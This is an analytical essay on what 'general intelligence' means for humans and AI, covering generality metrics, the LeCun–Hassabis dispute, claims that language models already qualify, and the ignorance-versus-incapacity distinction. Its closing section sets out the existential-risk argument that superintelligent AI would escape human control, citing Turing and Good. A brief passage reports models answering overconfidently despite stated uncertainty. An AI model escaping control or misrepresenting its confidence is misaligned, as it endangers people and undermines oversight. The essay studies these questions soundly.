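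They propose replacing AGI with Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence. A system has it if it can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks that humans can't do. They measure it by how quickly the system learns. They want a goal for AI to be achievable, consistent and testable, and they think each rival definition fails at least one of these requirements. They reject Legg and Hutter's definition as unachievable because no finite system can do well in every computable environment. They call Chollet's inconsistent because it describes human abilities as general, and OpenAI's untestable because the list of tasks to check keeps growing.

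The first objection does not apply to Legg and Hutter's formula, which has no pass mark. The third also applies to Goldfeder and colleagues' own proposal. Testing whether a system can learn to exceed humans at any human task would require a list of tasks at least as long as OpenAI's, and Goldfeder and colleagues do not specify what makes a task useful.

Goldfeder and colleagues' complaint about consistency is mostly about the word "general." A general hospital doesn't treat every illness, but it is general compared with an eye clinic. A system that met their definition could learn every human trade, so most people would call it AGI. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that words matter when a field chooses its goal, because researchers who think of humans as general may aim only to imitate them. That is a fair warning, but it isn't evidence about whether humans are narrow.

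### LeCun against Hassabis

The paper continues a public argument from December 2025, covered in The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. LeCun said on a podcast that there is "no such thing as general intelligence" and that the phrase really means human-level intelligence. He used chess as an example there too, saying that people play badly because they don't have enough memory to explore many lines of play at once.

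Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that any finite system must specialise to some extent in the kind of problem it learns from. But he called human brains "extremely general", because they are approximately Turing machines and could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He also thought it amazing that people whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess, science and the Boeing 747.

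A Turing machine is an idealised computer with unlimited memory that can carry out any calculation any computer can. A patient person with a pencil and endless paper could do the same by following a program. But at one step per second, that person would need almost 32 years to complete the billion steps an ordinary processor gets through in about a second. Replying to critics including Hassabis and Elon Musk, Goldfeder and colleagues argue that people have finite memory, time and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

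The appeal to Turing machines doesn't establish much, because following any program is much easier than finding the right one. A home computer from the 1980s could carry out any calculation if it had unlimited memory, but nobody thinks it was generally intelligent.

Hassabis's remark about inventing chess is better evidence, because it concerns what people have done with the memory and time they actually have. LeCun's point about blind spots is harder to answer, because nobody can list problems that people can't conceive of. But people can describe many problems they can't solve unaided. They can't find their way in the dark by listening to echoes, but they discovered that bats do this and built sonar.

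### A problem that no agent can solve

Yudkowsky gives an even more extreme example of a task that humans can't do. A hash function quickly turns any text into a string of digits of fixed length. If the function is secure, nobody can get from the hash back to the text by any method much better than guessing. Suppose someone chooses 512 binary digits at random, publishes their hash, and stores the digits in a small program that prints them on request. No superintelligence could find the digits by trying every possibility, because there are about 10¹⁵⁴, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The program is a trivial specialist, but at this one problem it beats every other agent, however intelligent, unless the other agent looks inside the program or tricks its owner.

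No agent can be best at everything. Yudkowsky replies that some agents can still be far more general than others. Generality comes in degrees, so a mind can be general without being able to do everything, just as a person can be rich without being able to afford everything. Humans can't reverse a secure hash, but they can learn far more domains than chimpanzees can.

On this view, generality is a matter of degree, and humans need not be at the top. Yudkowsky points out that people learn to walk more easily than they learn calculus, although calculus is objectively the easier problem. They also write computer programs with brains that evolved for different work. An AI that could rewrite its own code might give itself abilities designed for programming and become more general than humans, as humans are more general than chimpanzees.

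This answers the claim that nothing is general, but it relies on an easy comparison. It doesn't help much when comparing two minds that can each do many things the other can't.

### Separating generality from capability

Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, tried to measure degrees of generality. They think the phrase "general intelligence" combines two things, capability and generality. Capability is the level of difficulty an agent can reach, and generality is how completely it covers the tasks below that level. A brilliant specialist is very capable but not very general. A household assistant that could do a wide range of simple tasks, but nothing hard, would be very general but not very capable.

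The measure requires a difficulty, *h*, for every task. Let *ψ*(*h*) be the share of tasks of difficulty *h* that the agent solves. Plotted against difficulty, these shares form a curve, and capability is the area under it:

Ψ = ∫ *ψ*(*h*) d*h*

An agent that solves every task up to difficulty 5 and nothing harder has a capability of 5. So does an agent that solves half the tasks at every difficulty from 0 to 10. To tell them apart, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues calculate a second number, the spread:

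*S* = √(2*M* − Ψ²), where *M* = ∫ *h* × *ψ*(*h*) d*h*

*M* is larger when more of the agent's successes are on hard tasks. For a given capability, *M* is smallest when the agent solves everything up to some difficulty and nothing beyond. The spread *S* is then 0, so generality, which is 1/*S*, is infinite. For the agent that solves half of everything, *M* = 0.5 × 10²/2 = 25, and the spread is √(50 − 25) = 5.

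Here are five imaginary workers, with tasks that range in difficulty from 0 to 10:

| Worker | Tasks solved | Capability | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady beginner | All up to difficulty 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Steady worker | All up to difficulty 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Patchy worker | Half at every difficulty | 5 | 5 |
| Upside-down worker | Only those above difficulty 5 | 5 | about 7.1 |
| Patchy expert | 80% at every difficulty | 8 | 4 |

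The steady beginner is perfectly general and the least capable of the five. The patchy expert is the most capable but fails one in five of even the easiest tasks. Those failures may all come from a few domains the expert has neglected. The calculation doesn't require a list of domains, because a specialist's failures at easy tasks are enough to increase the spread.

Spread can mislead when agents differ in capability. Suppose 1 per cent of the tasks at every difficulty are about chess, and a program solves all of those and nothing else. Its capability is 0.1 and its spread is about 1, so by this measure it is four times as general as the patchy expert. Its spread is small only because it has so few successes. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues therefore adjust for capability by comparing an agent's spread with that of an equally capable agent whose success rate is the same at every difficulty.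 After the adjustment, the chess program and the patchy expert score exactly the same, because each one's success rate is constant across difficulties. This is still odd, because the expert can do 80 times as many tasks. The adjusted measure shows whether an agent fails at easy tasks while succeeding at hard ones, but by generality people usually also mean how many things an agent can do, so one has to look at capability as well.

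Capability and generality do not always go together in practice. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues compared 48 people with 12 computer programs on puzzles about series of letters. Two programs that looked for arithmetical patterns were very capable but less general than most of the people. They solved some difficult series with such patterns but failed at simple series with other patterns. In a maze test with 496 people, capability and adjusted generality were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.03. About 13 per cent of the people did worse on the easy mazes than on the hard ones.

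The results also depend on how one measures difficulty. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues examined 419 programs that identify the species of an iris from the size of its petals and sepals. They first counted a flower as difficult if many of the flowers most similar to it belonged to other species, and then if a decision tree needed many questions to classify it. The two measures ranked different programs as the most general.

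Difficulty is even harder to compare across domains. A calculator easily multiplies two ten-digit numbers, which is hard for a person, but it can't recognise a friend, which a person does easily. If a task's difficulty is the share of people who fail it, people will look general almost automatically, because the tasks they fail will be the ones that count as hard. Deriving difficulty from the task itself avoids this problem. For the letter puzzles, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues used a variant of Kolmogorov complexity that also counts running time. They think a universal measure of difficulty may be possible, but they don't yet have one.

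### Strange intelligence

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue that ranking minds on a single scale requires arbitrary choices. They define intelligence much as Legg and Hutter do, and call it more general the wider the range of goals and environments it covers. But there are enormous numbers of both, and there is no neutral way to sort them into types and decide how much each type should count. If one scoring system rates a machine's intelligence at 3.56, another that is about as plausible will give a very different result.

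They also think people usually make these choices in their own favour. Apes presumably have general intelligence even though they are bad at spelling. Human plans succeed only in very particular surroundings, and nearly all would fail in the deep sea or in interstellar space. Putting a language model in a desert without electricity and then calling it unintelligent would be as unfair as a dolphin blaming people for their poor skills in the ocean.

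The measure proposed by Hernández-Orallo and colleagues replaces one number with two, but this objection still applies. Somebody has to choose the tasks and a way to measure their difficulty, and the iris programs show that the choice of difficulty measure can change the ranking.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel call human intelligence "familiar" and artificial intelligence "strange". An intelligence is familiar to the extent that it resembles our own in what it does or how it works. A dog's intelligence is more familiar than an octopus's. Chilson and Schwitzgebel regard AI as the strangest intelligence people have met so far, and they expect AI systems to be superhuman in some domains and subhuman in others. Even within one domain, a system may combine remarkable insight with mistakes that few people would make.

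Part of this idea comes from the philosopher Susan Schneider, who calls chatbots such as ChatGPT "savant systems" because they are far better than people at some things and far worse at others. She contrasts them with "strict AGI", a machine that would behave indistinguishably from a normal person on ordinary cognitive tasks. To turn a chatbot into strict AGI, engineers would have to remove some of its abilities as well as fix its weaknesses. Schneider sees no reason for them to do that on the way to superintelligence, so people who expect a humanlike machine to come first may be caught off guard.

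Schneider's argument is compatible with a single scale of general intelligence, because a machine could pass the human level overall with a mix of strengths very unlike a human's. Chilson and Schwitzgebel go further and deny that the scale has a well-defined top.

Researchers can alter a photograph so slightly that people notice no difference, yet an image-recognition program that labelled the original correctly gives the altered version an absurd label. Critics, including Marcus, have taken such failures as evidence that these programs never really learned the concepts. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite 2019 experiments by Andrew Ilyas and others, who found that the programs respond consistently to features people can't see. So the error may come from an unfamiliar way of recognising objects that works well on most pictures. Optical illusions show that people make systematic errors too, but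 we don't conclude from them that humans lack general intelligence.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that a bizarre failure at one or a few tasks reveals a blind spot but does not by itself show that a system lacks general intelligence. They also say that success at one or a few tasks does not by itself show that a system has it. For example, an excellent score on an IQ test doesn't show that a machine has the broad abilities that might go with such a score in a person.

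This seems right, because both inferences depend on abilities that go together in people. An adult who can't count the letters in a short word probably can't keep accounts either, but in a machine the two abilities may be unrelated.

But bizarre errors still matter. A hospital that uses a program to read scans needs to know about them, whether or not the program is generally intelligent. Enough of them, across enough unrelated tasks, would also be evidence that a system is narrow, though Chilson and Schwitzgebel don't say how many. The comparison with optical illusions is a little generous. A person who sees two equal lines as unequal can measure them and learn to distrust the impression. A system that keeps making the same mistake however often someone corrects it has a more serious problem than an illusion or ignorance of an unfamiliar subject.

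### Is a person more general than a chess program?

If generality has countless dimensions, it may seem impossible to say that one mind is more general than another. On the strictest comparison, a mind is more general than another only if it is at least as good in every domain and better in some. By that standard, a person isn't more general than a chess program, because the program plays better chess, and nearly all pairs of minds would be impossible to compare.

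A less strict method is to try many weightings of the domains and see whether the ranking changes. Suppose a person scores 0.5 in each of 100 domains, while a chess program scores 1 in chess and 0 in the other 99. The person's weighted average is 0.5 whatever the weights are, and the program's average equals the weight of chess. The program scores higher only if chess has more weight than the other 99 domains combined. No sensible weighting does that, so one can call the person more general without choosing exact weights. Chilson and Schwitzgebel agree that chess machines are narrower than people "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness".

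Chess is a single domain because one program plays all the openings with the same skills. This answers the objection that chess could be split into thousands of domains, one for each opening and type of endgame.

Comparisons between people and language models are less clear. Suppose a model scores 0.9 in 60 of the domains and 0.1 in the other 40. With equal weights its average is 0.58, above the person's 0.5. If the 40 weak domains count double, its average falls to about 0.44 and the person is ahead. Both weightings are reasonable, so the question of which is more general may have no answer. The word "bigger" works the same way. An elephant is bigger than a mouse by any measure, but whether it is bigger than a giraffe depends on whether we compare weight or height.

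These scores measure what each mind can do now. If they measured what each mind could learn instead, the chess program would score no better, because it can't learn any of the other 99 domains. The language model might score much better, depending on how many of its 40 weak domains it could learn.

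## Why missing knowledge does not by itself make a system non-general

A weak domain counts for much less against a mind if the mind could learn that domain. A short argument about people shows why:

1. Humans are generally intelligent.
2. Every human is ignorant of most domains.
3. So a mind can be ignorant of a domain, or even of most domains, and still be generally intelligent.

A judge who knows no chemistry can still have general intelligence, so ignorance of a domain doesn't rule it out. Gaps in a machine's knowledge are therefore not enough reason to deny that it is generally intelligent, though this argument gives no reason to believe that it is.

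### Whether the premises hold

People are ignorant of most things. The world has about 7,000 languages, so even someone who speaks five doesn't know more than 99.9 per cent of them. O'Reilly's *Closer to AGI?* (2022) gives the example of a person who plays chess and Go but not xiangqi, a Chinese relative of chess, and who plays the piano but not the violin. That person could presumably learn other games, but doesn't have to learn them all to count as intelligent. Even if all languages count as a single domain, people have gaps across domains too, since few know law, medicine, farming and engineering.

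Every healthy adult knows that a dropped cup falls and that other people can be mistaken, so the example of humans can't show that a system could lack such basic knowledge and still be general. The argument therefore doesn't cover a machine that knows tax law but doesn't know that cups fall.

LeCun rejects the premise that humans are generally intelligent. So does *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, which says that people would probably be hopeless at predicting what a complicated, randomly chosen computer program does. That is a limit on what people can learn, so someone who calls humans non-general because of such limits can still agree that ignorance alone does not make a system non-general. Calling humans non-general because they are ignorant of most fields assumes that ignorance does make a system non-general, which is the rule the argument is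 meant to test.

A more serious problem is that "ignorant" can mean different things for people and machines. A judge who knows no chemistry could learn it from a course, but a chess program couldn't. If both count as ignorant in the same sense, the argument seems to excuse the chess program too. The argument therefore works only for gaps in knowledge that the system could fill with enough time and teaching, not for an inability to learn the subject at all.

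### Being able to learn and having learned

If general intelligence is a capacity to acquire competence, a gap in knowledge is compatible with it, because something can have a capacity without exercising it. In *De Anima*, book II, chapter 5, Aristotle distinguished three senses in which someone is a knower. One person is a knower only because humans can acquire knowledge. Another has learned grammar and can use it at will unless something prevents it. A third is using that knowledge now to recognise a particular letter A.

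| State | Example | What leads to the next state |
|---|---|---|
| Able to learn | Has never studied Mandarin | Months or years of study |
| Has learned | Speaks Mandarin but is asleep | Waking up and having something to say |
| Using what was learned | Is ordering lunch in Mandarin | – |

Aristotle thought that someone who can learn and someone who has learned both have a potential, but in different ways. He compared this to the different things we mean when we say that a boy can be a general and that a grown man can. Learning replaces ignorance with knowledge, whereas starting to use knowledge only brings out what was already there. Aristotle drew this distinction to explain perception, so applying it to general intelligence goes beyond his text, but it fits the definitions based on learning well. Someone who fails a grammar test may still be able to learn grammar, just as someone who is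 asleep may already have learned it.

Philosophers of action draw a related distinction between general and specific abilities. A pianist in a room without a piano has the general ability to play but not the specific ability, which also requires an opportunity to play here and now. Similarly, a bright child in a village with no school has the general ability to learn algebra but perhaps no chance to learn it this year. An algebra test can't distinguish this child from one who could never learn algebra.

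Language models may have gaps of this kind. In Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), a philosophy blog discussion, one contributor described research by law professors in which models decided cases more like law students than like judges. The proposed explanation is that models learn from written judgments, which leave out some of the judges' actual reasons. Law students have the same gap, and those who later work in a court can fill it. Nobody can say whether a model could do the same until it has had comparable experience.

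A system counts as able to learn something only if it could acquire the competence through its own response to experience or teaching, rather than by having its parts replaced. With enough rebuilding, engineers could turn a toaster into a Mandarin speaker, but the toaster has no capacity to learn Mandarin. The distinction between learning and being rebuilt is usually obvious for people but often unclear for machines.

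### Routes and maps

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares accordingly advise judging generality by how much something learns rather than how much it knows. They give this advice in *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

To show what they mean by learning, they compare two people who have just moved to a new town. Alice memorises separate routes from her house to the hardware store, the grocery store and her office. Beth studies a map. Alice may be faster on the routes she knows, but Beth can drive anywhere, avoid rush-hour traffic, and use what she has learned to design streets for another town.

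If the town has 50 places worth visiting, a driver who relied only on memorised routes would need 1,225 of them, one for each pair of places. A new shop would add 50 more routes to memorise, while Beth would only have to mark the shop on her map.

Alice lacks only knowledge, which she could get tomorrow by buying a map. The example bears on general intelligence only if we imagine a system that can do nothing except memorise routes. Such a system might take in far more information than Beth and still get lost when the council closed a road. So "how much it learns" has to cover both the amount of information a system absorbs and how well it can use that information on new problems, which is harder to measure. Yudkowsky and Soares say that they have no formal definition of generality and that they find this unsatisfying.

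### Stupidity as the test

*General intelligence test*, a post on LessWrong, proposes a test that seems to conflict with the argument from ignorance. It defines a general intelligence as one that "doesn't perform stupidly in a novel environment". The post grew out of the criticism that a builder who knows the questions in the Turing test, or imitation game, in advance can prepare a program to pass. It therefore recommends that examiners keep the test secret, choose it from outside the machine's area of competence, and change the rules halfway through.

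However, an ignorant newcomer will often do badly, and several readers complained that the post never defined "stupidly". One pointed out that people fail at tasks as mundane as finding a typo in a web page's code. The post concedes that humans are stupid in many domains and that generality is therefore a matter of degree.

Another reader replied by distinguishing adaptability from knowledge. Adaptability is how quickly an agent finds actions with good consequences in a new environment. Knowledge is the range of environments to which it has already adapted, and how well. A machine can have plenty of knowledge but hardly any adaptability, because its designers may have done the adapting. The reader concluded that an AI could do the jobs of knowledge workers once it had their knowledge, but would need adaptability to do the job of producing such workers.

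With this distinction, the test no longer conflicts with the argument. A tourist who presses the wrong button on a foreign ticket machine is ignorant, but one who presses it twenty times while the machine keeps returning the money is being stupid. Examiners test adaptability if they ignore early mistakes and look at whether the mistakes continue, whereas every human would fail if they counted every mistake from the start.

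How a system handles its own ignorance is also evidence of whether it is general. A sensible person who doesn't know the Mandarin word for "kettle" will say so or look it up rather than make one up. In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a discussion on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, one reader argued that a philosophy professor could tell you roughly where her own answers were likely to be weak, whereas a language model's errors were unpredictable. *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, describes a supporting experiment in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. When the evidence was thin or mixed, people often lowered their confidence or withheld judgement, while the models tended to give confident answers even when the input stated that the evidence was uncertain. Missing knowledge doesn't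 excuse that failure, because the input contained the warning. The study dates from 2025, so it is poor evidence about today's models.

### The claim that language models already qualify

*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), a commentary in *Nature*, is the best-known recent work to appeal to ordinary human limits. It argued that language models had already achieved general intelligence. It starts from a common informal definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. This requires enough breadth across domains and enough depth within them, and the commentary judges how much is enough by using clear examples, such as humans, who are generally intelligent, and pocket calculators, which aren't.

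ZDNet Korea's *튜링테스트는 통과했지만…AI가 사람처럼 생각할 필요가 있을까* reports an argument that general intelligence doesn't require four things. The first is perfection, since nobody expects every physicist to match Einstein. The second is having every ability, since an octopus can control its eight arms independently and many insects see light that people can't. The third is a human-like design. The fourth is superintelligence, since no human would qualify if it were required.

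Instead of a single test, they propose three levels of evidence:

| Level | Examples of evidence |
|---|---|
| Turing test | Passing school exams, adequate conversation, simple reasoning |
| Expert | Gold-medal results at international olympiads, PhD-level problems in several fields, fluency in dozens of languages |
| Superhuman | Revolutionary scientific discoveries, consistently beating the best experts in many fields |

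Chen and colleagues held that models had reached the Turing-test and expert levels. Erika Johnson, writing for their university, cites as evidence a March 2025 study in which people judged GPT-4.5 to be human 73 per cent of the time, more often than they judged the actual humans to be human. Chen and colleagues thought the superhuman level was too much to demand, because hardly any person reaches it. OpenAI's later solution to the Navier–Stokes problem is some evidence that models have reached even that level.

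Chen and colleagues use human limits to set the standard, then use what models can already do to show that the models meet it. The argument from ignorance has only the first step. Chen and colleagues' informal definition also doesn't specify which humans it means. The LessWrong post *if your agi definition excludes most humans it sucks* objects that definitions requiring whatever any human can do demand a genius's abilities but present this as an ordinary human standard.

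They also reject the objection that models only rearrange their training data, because models solve new, unpublished mathematical problems and training in programming improves their reasoning in other fields. They answer the objection that models have no model of the world by saying that having one just means being able to predict what would happen in different circumstances. A current model can predict that a glass dropped on a tiled floor will break and a pillow won't. They don't think intelligence requires a body either, because people would consider an alien intelligent even if it communicated only by radio.

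Chen and colleagues are less convincing when they answer the objection that language models need vast amounts of data, while children learn a concept from a few examples. They say that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays just as well as one who took a single year. That is true of chess, but if both masters took up xiangqi, one would expect the faster learner to be ahead after a year. Under definitions based on learning, such as Chollet's, this difference in learning speed is a difference in intelligence.

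Will Conner, commenting on Daily Nous, made a similar point about goals. He found it plausible that a general intelligence must carry knowledge from one domain to another and form new goals when a situation calls for them. Chen and colleagues had granted that models don't form independent goals, but compared them to the oracle at Delphi, which answered only when someone asked. The comparison shows that something can be intelligent even if it only responds to questions, but not that it could handle a changing situation in which nobody knew what to ask.

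### Does good behaviour prove intelligence?

Edward Feser, a philosopher in the Aristotelian tradition, raises a more basic objection in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence* (2026). He argues that Chen and colleagues never define intelligence in a way that separates real intelligence from a good imitation. Someone who defined gold as a yellow metal could "prove" that pyrite was gold. Feser defines intelligence as the capacity to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions and reason logically from one proposition to another. On his account, skill at mathematics, language and science follows from that capacity, though immaturity or brain damage can block the skill.

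An infant who can't do mathematics still has the intelligence from which mathematical skill would normally follow, which supports the argument from ignorance. But a reader of Feser's blog noticed that brain damage can also prevent someone from forming concepts and reasoning, so Feser's account of what is essential to intelligence doesn't explain which abilities a person can lose while remaining intelligent.

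Feser denies that machines have any of this capacity. He thinks they process symbols by their physical properties, not their meanings, so better results only make the imitation more convincing, as better tricks make a stage magician more convincing. If he is right, a machine's ignorance of chemistry doesn't matter, because a machine that knew all of chemistry wouldn't be intelligent either. His dispute with Chen and colleagues is therefore more about whether machines have intelligence at all than about how general it is. His objection doesn't apply under Legg and Hutter's definition, which covers only success at goals, because a plan that works counts as a success however it was produced.

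Feser also argues that showing what general intelligence doesn't require is no substitute for positive evidence that a system has it, and anyone who relies on the argument from ignorance should accept this. Suppose someone claims that a stone is intelligent and answers every objection by saying that intelligence needn't resemble ours. Each reply might be true, but there would still be no reason to think that the stone was intelligent.

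Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, argues that we don't need intelligence to explain what language models do, because people built them and know that they work by predicting the next piece of text. But explaining how something works doesn't seem to rule out its being intelligent. People would still be intelligent if neuroscientists one day explained everything they do in terms of brain cells. Knowing that a model predicts text also doesn't explain how it gets a particular new problem right.

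In *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, Salvaggio (2026) thinks it is circular to build a system to produce the outward signs of thought and then use those signs as evidence of thought. The worry is reasonable for conversation, because the Turing test mostly measures whether a system sounds human. It is much weaker for a mathematical proof, because sounding like a mathematician doesn't make a proof correct.

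Quattrociocchi and colleagues raise the objection most relevant to generality. They say that the original definitions of AGI required a system to cope with novelty, while Chen and colleagues rely on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks. They cite medical models that remained accurate even when key inputs were missing, yet became unstable after minor changes to the test. Accuracy without key inputs is worrying, as it would be if a doctor gave the right diagnosis without looking at the X-ray. They also compare models to pigeons that learned to sort photographs by whether they contained people, and could do the same with new photographs, but showed no sign of flexible reasoning beyond that.

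Their distinction between performance and generality is sound, but it also means that low scores on unfamiliar tasks don't prove that a system can't learn them, just as high scores on familiar tasks don't prove that it can learn new ones. Some of their evidence is also now out of date. They played down AI proofs of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős because the models had mostly recombined known techniques and some of the problems were obscure, but the Navier–Stokes problem is well known.

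### Ignorance and incapacity in five cases

The clearest example is a person who knows no Mandarin. Over a billion people speak it, and adults from other countries learn it every year. Unless there is some special reason to think this person couldn't learn it, they only lack knowledge, which is not evidence against their general intelligence.

A chess program doesn't know Mandarin because it can't learn it. However long Deep Blue ran and however many Mandarin textbooks it was given, it would still only search through chess moves. Programmers could attach a translation program, but that would add a second narrow system without enabling the first to learn anything. In the discussion under *General intelligence test*, one participant said that only skills a machine had developed without such "bolt-ons" could prove that it was generally intelligent. Another replied that humans also have specialised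 systems, for vision, movement and speech, which their general intelligence couldn't replace. A system with bolt-ons can still be generally intelligent, but their abilities are not evidence that the rest of the system can learn.

In a comment on Daily Nous, the philosopher Tim Maudlin objected to Chen and colleagues with the example of a lookup table. In principle, a large enough table could store a good reply to everything anyone might type, yet nobody would call it intelligent. Maudlin concludes that good replies aren't enough, and that it matters how a system produces them. Shoppers can recognise fruit at a glance, but they would have to be more careful if they knew that engineers had been making imitation fruit.

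Suppose people choose from 10,000 words and type 100 words in a conversation. Such a table would then need 10,000¹⁰⁰ = 10⁴⁰⁰ entries, while the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Maudlin rightly says that this doesn't affect his point, which is about what is possible in principle, but it does matter for real machines. A language model is far too small to store an entry for each conversation it can handle, so it must compute its replies from something much more compact. It therefore isn't a lookup table of this kind, though that doesn't prove that it understands anything.

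The table would also seem to learn. If you spent the first 60 words teaching it a card game, the entry for that exact conversation would contain a sensible next move. But its makers would have had to anticipate your lesson, so the adaptability would be theirs. The difference between the table and a system that can learn would show at the 101st word, for which the table has no entry and no way to produce one. The table therefore can't handle anything it has no entry for, however small the gap.

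Henry Molaison's case is harder. In 1953, a surgeon removed part of his brain to treat his epilepsy. Afterwards he could hardly form any lasting memories of facts or events, though he still scored above average on intelligence tests. With practice, he got better at tracing a star he could see only in a mirror, but on later days he didn't remember having done it before. If he never learned Mandarin after the operation, it was because he was unable to. He could apply a new rule while he kept it in mind, but he couldn't build up a language over several years.

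He had lost much of the ability to learn, on which some definitions of intelligence are based, yet few people would deny that he was generally intelligent. One explanation is that he still had what he had learned in 27 years and could combine it in new ways. A person who had never formed a lasting memory would have no language and could do very little. The case suggests that general intelligence includes what a mind can already do across domains, as well as its ability to learn.

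One reader of Daily Nous compared language models to people with Korsakoff's syndrome, a disorder that causes severe memory loss, because the models don't recall earlier conversations. He didn't think this deficit meant that a person or a model lacked general intelligence. A model's knowledge is in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and these usually stay fixed once training ends. But the model can still learn from the text it is given. For example, if a story introduces a character with the invented name Zorba Quillfeather, the model will predict "Quillfeather" the next time "Zorba" appears, even though the name wasn't in its training data. Researchers have found small circuits inside models, called induction heads, that locate an earlier use of the current word and repeat what came next. One contributor to Leiter Reports cited them as evidence against the idea that models only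 fill in gaps between examples from their training.

According to Huxiu, GPT-6 Astra invented its own notation to keep track of unfamiliar environments, but it couldn't carry it over from one task to the next. In Aristotle's terms, such a model can learn something and use it straight away, but it can't retain that knowledge for later use. When the conversation ends, it keeps only its ability to learn.

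So whether such a model merely lacks knowledge of a field or is unable to learn it depends on how much it has to read. Suppose a model can take in a million words at once. If a 200,000-word textbook is enough to teach it the field, it merely lacks the knowledge. If the field requires five million words of reading and practice, the model can't hold all of it at once, so it can't learn the field unless it can make do with notes.

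Developers can also train the model further. This is more like teaching the model than modifying it by hand, since the same procedure works for many fields and the developers needn't work out the answers themselves. But then the model can learn only together with its training procedure, not on its own once training is finished. For example, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the algorithms behind the program AlphaGo can also learn to play excellent chess, but a copy that had finished training on Go couldn't learn chess from a book.

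*What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) makes a similar distinction for current AI as a whole, between shortcomings that developers can fix within the present approach and structural gaps that the approach can't close. This distinction helps predict what the next model will be able to do. But even if developers fix a shortcoming in next year's model, it can still be an incapacity in this year's.

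### When gaps add up

A single gap in knowledge is weak evidence that a system lacks general intelligence, but a system that fails in hundreds of domains starts to look incapable. The strength of that evidence depends mainly on whether anyone has tried to teach the system those domains.

A machine's failure in a domain that nobody has taught it is only weak evidence that it can't learn new domains, because it would probably fail either way. Suppose the probability of failure is 0.9 if it can learn and 0.99 if it can't. One such failure multiplies the odds that it can't learn by 0.99/0.9 = 1.1, and ten multiply them by only about 2.6. Failure is much stronger evidence when somebody has taught the machine each domain well. Suppose the probability of failure is then 0.1 if it can learn and 0.9 if it can't. Each failure multiplies the odds by 9, and three multiply them by 729.

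That calculation treats every failure as independent, but many failures can have a single cause. Helen Keller lost her sight and hearing at 19 months. Before Anne Sullivan began to teach her in 1887, an examiner could have listed hundreds of subjects she knew nothing about, and might have concluded that she couldn't learn. She lacked a way for language to reach her. Once Sullivan supplied one by spelling words into her hand, Keller learned quickly, and she graduated from Radcliffe College in 1904. Her case also shows that some gaps matter more than others, since ignorance of language blocks much more learning than ignorance of chemistry or ethics does.

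Failures that continue after teaching are the most worrying, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel's defence of a few bizarre errors doesn't cover them. The language model trained on pre-1931 text is an intermediate case. It did poorly at Python after seeing only a few examples, which is some evidence of a limit, but a person who had read one page about Python might not have done much better.

Appealing to missing knowledge might seem to excuse any failure, since a defender can always say that the machine hasn't learned that domain yet. One contributor to Leiter Reports described asking language models to draw a possum with its body parts labelled. They drew the animal well but attached the labels more or less at random, so that "ear" might point to a foot. Another contributor replied that this was probably just an engineering problem, which the companies would solve within one to three years. That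 may well have been true, but it was a prediction about later models. Testing whether the models of the time merely lacked knowledge would have required correcting their labels and then asking for a labelled drawing of another animal, such as a badger.

Dismissing every success is as bad as excusing every failure, because in both cases a person has stopped learning from the evidence. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* describes how the standard for machine intelligence keeps changing as machines improve. Chen and colleagues make the same complaint about critics who respond to every success by predicting that models will fail at the next task.

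Missing knowledge excuses a failure only if the excuse comes with a prediction that could turn out to be false. Someone who says that a machine is merely ignorant of xiangqi should say what teaching it would need and roughly how long it would take to play a decent game. If it gets that teaching and still can't play, the excuse has failed. The prediction also has to be reasonable, and nobody should be able to save the claim by asking for another million lessons each time the machine fails.

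Missing knowledge is also a weaker excuse for a system that has had plenty of opportunity to learn. One contributor to Leiter Reports complained that Chen and colleagues set the bar too low, because AI has access to far more data, memory and computing power than any person, and a human with the same resources would probably do at least as well. Most people who can't play xiangqi have never read the rules, but the training data of a model trained on much of the internet probably includes them many times, along with records of games. O'Reilly gives an example from 2022, when the language model GPT-3 wrote an article about the United Methodist Church and got basic facts wrong, such as how often its general conference meets. The writer who reported this suspected that most of the facts had been available to GPT-3, which would mean that it had failed to learn them despite having the opportunity.

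## Whether the argument for existential risk uses one notion of intelligence

The best-known argument that advanced AI threatens humanity uses the word "intelligence" in both of its premises. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the word changes its meaning from one premise to the other. They reconstruct the argument as follows:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
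2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a comparable permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Müller and Cannon call the first premise the singularity claim. In 1951, Alan Turing similarly wrote that thinking machines would probably soon outstrip human powers and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good reasoned that a machine far better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, so it could build still better ones and leave human intelligence far behind. A reader objected that most people who worry about AI believe only that it could escape human control, not that it definitely would. Müller and Cannon replied that the argument might not need the stronger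 claim, and it doesn't, because its conclusion is only about a risk.

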